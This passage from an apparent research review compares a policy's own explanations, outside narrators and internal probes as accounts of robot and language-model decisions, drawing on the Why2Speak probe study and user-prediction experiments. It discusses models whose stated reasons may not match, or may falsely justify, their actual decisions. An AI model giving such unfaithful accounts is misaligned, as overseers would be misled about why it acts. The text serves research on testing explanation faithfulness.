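To get the better score, an operator gives up the ability to control the model through its text. That text strongly affects the text-first driving model. A fixed text that always recommended turning right lowered the model's direction score from 72.14 to 11.84, and reversing only the directions in the model's own text lowered it to 16.80.

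The policy can also act sooner. A driving decision takes three tokens and its explanation about 130, so the researchers calculate that stopping after the decision is about 44 times faster. For the arm, which uses seven action tokens and about 172 text tokens, stopping early is about 26 times faster. But an operator who wants to read the explanation before the robot moves loses this advantage, because the action has to wait for the text.

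The study measures only the quality of the actions, so nobody has shown that these later explanations are true. The policy could in principle give a better account than an outside narrator, because it writes its text with access to the internal states that produced the action. But it isn't trained to give such an account. Its training pairs the recorded decision with the same explanation that the text-first policy learns, so it practises explaining correct decisions.

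This could cause trouble when the decision is wrong. Suppose the exit sign points right and the policy turns left. The policy might describe the sign correctly and contradict its decision, or falsely report that the sign points left. Researchers could test this by replacing the decision with its opposite and having the policy explain it. If the policy justified both directions equally well from the same image, an operator would learn little from either explanation.

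### *Why2Speak*: checking stated reasons against internal probes

*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) comes closest to comparing built-in reports with internal probes on the same policy. The policies it studies are language models rather than robot policies. They read part of a group conversation and choose whether to speak or stay silent. The test set comes from about 16,000 synthetic conversations, and speaking is correct at about 13% of the decision points.

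Each conversation contains one of five reasons to speak: correcting a fact, defining a concept, providing data, identifying a source, or drawing the discussion together. The main model, Qwen3-8B, can write its reasoning before it decides or decide directly. Mendi and Bent also trained three versions of it. One learned only the final decision. A second practised with a reward for correct decisions. The third could earn a bonus:

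r = (1 if the decision is correct) × (1 + 0.3 · dep),

where dep is 1 if finishing the reasoning changes the decision compared with cutting it short.

The overall score in the table is macro-F1, which gives speaking and silence equal weight.

| Policy | Writes reasoning | Overall score | Speaks when it shouldn't | Silent when it should speak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | No | 0.096 | 98.9% | 2.6% |
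| Base model | Yes | 0.536 | 23.2% | 57.9% |
| Trained on decisions only | No | 0.620 | 27.6% | 7.9% |
| Trained on decisions only | Yes | 0.367 | 62.4% | 23.7% |
| Rewarded for correct decisions | Yes | 0.520 | 32.9% | 39.5% |
| Rewarded with the bonus | Yes | 0.549 | 25.4% | 47.4% |

The best policy here gives no reasons, and its score drops sharply when it has to write them. Those reasons may not show how the policy decides when it doesn't write any. The same concern applies to robot policies with separate "act" and "think" modes.

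**When the decision forms.** Mendi and Bent trained probes to predict the model's decision from its internal activations. Before the base model wrote anything, the probe scored 0.664, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. That was barely more than the 0.631 of a classifier that read only the conversation. The probe's score stayed near that level until three quarters of the way through the reasoning and reached 0.976 at the end. For the policy trained on decisions only, a probe scored 0.997 before the policy wrote any text.

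This suggests that the reasoning model makes its decision while it writes. The final score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the text may already state the decision by then, and the probe could be detecting those words. Complete conversations also showed a modest early signal that was missing from the short extracts used in the main test.

To test whether the text affects the decision, they cut it in half, which changed 27.7% of the decisions. Replacing all of it with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%. The difference of 12.6 percentage points shows that the content of the reasoning had a modest effect. Without the filler test, readers could mistake the disruption caused by missing text for an effect of its meaning. Duan and colleagues' test of shortened robot reasoning would benefit from the same control.

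GPT-5 sorted each written explanation into one of the five categories of reasons. The explanation's category matched the one the conversation was designed to call for 37.8% of the time for the base model, 42.5% after training for correct decisions, and 47.4% after training with the bonus. These increases don't show that the explanations became more faithful, because the reason the conversation was designed to call for may not have been the one the model used.

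To check the stated reasons against the model's internals, Mendi and Bent trained probes on examples where the stated reason matched the conversation's category. They then applied the probes to 82 to 89 examples per policy where the two differed. The table shows how often the probe's answer matched the stated reason and how often it matched the category.

| Policy | Before text: stated reason | Before text: conversation's category | After text: stated reason | After text: conversation's category |
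|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.258 | 0.348 | 0.404 | 0.202 |
| Rewarded for correct decisions | 0.512 | 0.202 | 0.512 | 0.143 |
| Rewarded with the bonus | 0.293 | 0.366 | 0.390 | 0.195 |

A probe applied after the model writes its explanation can recover what the model has just written, because those words are now part of its internal state. The probe's agreement with the stated reason is then almost circular. Applying the probe before the explanation avoids this, but the model may not have formed a reason yet. The probe may also detect the kind of conversation, whether or not that will determine the decision.

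Mendi and Bent report that, for two of the policies, agreement with the stated reason largely disappears when measured before the text. For the policy rewarded for correct decisions, the rate is 0.512 both before and after the text, although neither result is statistically clear.

The categories are unreliable. Two people sorted 120 explanations and chose the same category for only 38.3% of them, though one person agreed with GPT-5 on 55.0% and the other on 65.8%. The rise from 0.378 to 0.474 is small compared with this disagreement. Retraining with different random seeds also changed the text's measured influence more than changing the reward did. The study is therefore better evidence about how to test explanations than about which reward makes them faithful.

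### What people can predict from a robot's signals

Even a faithful report doesn't help much if people can't predict the robot's behaviour from it. In *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026) showed 210 people short videos of Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot. After each of ten videos, participants predicted the robot's next action, choosing from options such as turning left, stopping or letting a pedestrian pass.

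| Signal | Correct predictions | Confidence, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 14% | about 4.7 |
| Body movement | about 44% | about 4.2 |
| Lights | about 58% | – |
| Speech | about 82% | above 5.5 |
| Written text | about 88% | above 5.5 |

This strongly supports using words. Body movement made people more accurate but slightly less confident, which also shows that confidence is a poor guide to understanding. Contradictory signals reduced trust only slightly, so people may keep relying on a robot whose words and movements disagree.

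However, the researchers scripted the signals, and a display that reads "TURNING LEFT" practically gives the answer. A policy's own text would sometimes be wrong or less specific.

Other studies use harder questions. In *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025), ten people followed a robot's plan one statement at a time and guessed which of three goals the robot had. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) taught people how two simulated robots behave, then asked them to predict the robots' actions in new environments. Neither these studies nor Zhang and colleagues' study of after-the-fact explanations used reports that a VLA had learned to write, and no published user study appears to have used them.

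### An experiment with all three on one robot

A direct comparison would need a robot policy that writes its intent before it acts and whose network researchers can inspect. They would record the same episodes for all three methods, including failures and scenes with unfamiliar objects. At a chosen moment in each episode, they would save the simulator's state and collect three reports:

- the policy's own text;
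- a description from an outside narrator that receives the video and instruction up to that moment, but not the policy's text;
- the output of a probe on the policy's internal numbers from before it starts writing.

Each report would then have to help answer two questions. The first is what happens next, for example whether the gripper will close on the bowl, close on the spoon or miss both. The second is what the robot would do if the scene changed, for example if the bowl and spoon traded places. Researchers could check the second answer by making that change in the saved simulation and running the policy. If the policy starts from random noise, they would need several runs to see how often it makes each choice.

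A person would read each report and make the prediction, because the built-in text may not address the changed scene. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) defines simulatability as how well someone can predict a model's outputs from its explanations. The paper also warns that a language model in the reader's place can make predictions without using the explanation. A person who knows that robots usually pick up bowls might also predict correctly without using the report.

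Some readers should therefore receive no report, and others a report from a different episode. Suppose readers predict correctly 60% of the time without a report, 61% with one from another episode, and 80% with the right one. The report's content would then account for about 19 percentage points of the improvement. Telling a method that gives 80% from one that gives 70% would take roughly 290 independent episodes per method, far more than the 20 trials per task in many robot studies.

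These questions measure how well each report predicts behaviour. To test whether a report also reflects how the policy chooses, researchers would need to edit the policy's text and the internal numbers that the probe reads, one at a time. If only the edit to the internal numbers changed which object the arm went to, the probe would be closer to the cause of the movement than the text. Researchers should repeat the comparison on several separately trained copies of the policy, because *Why2Speak* found that a single training run can be misleading.
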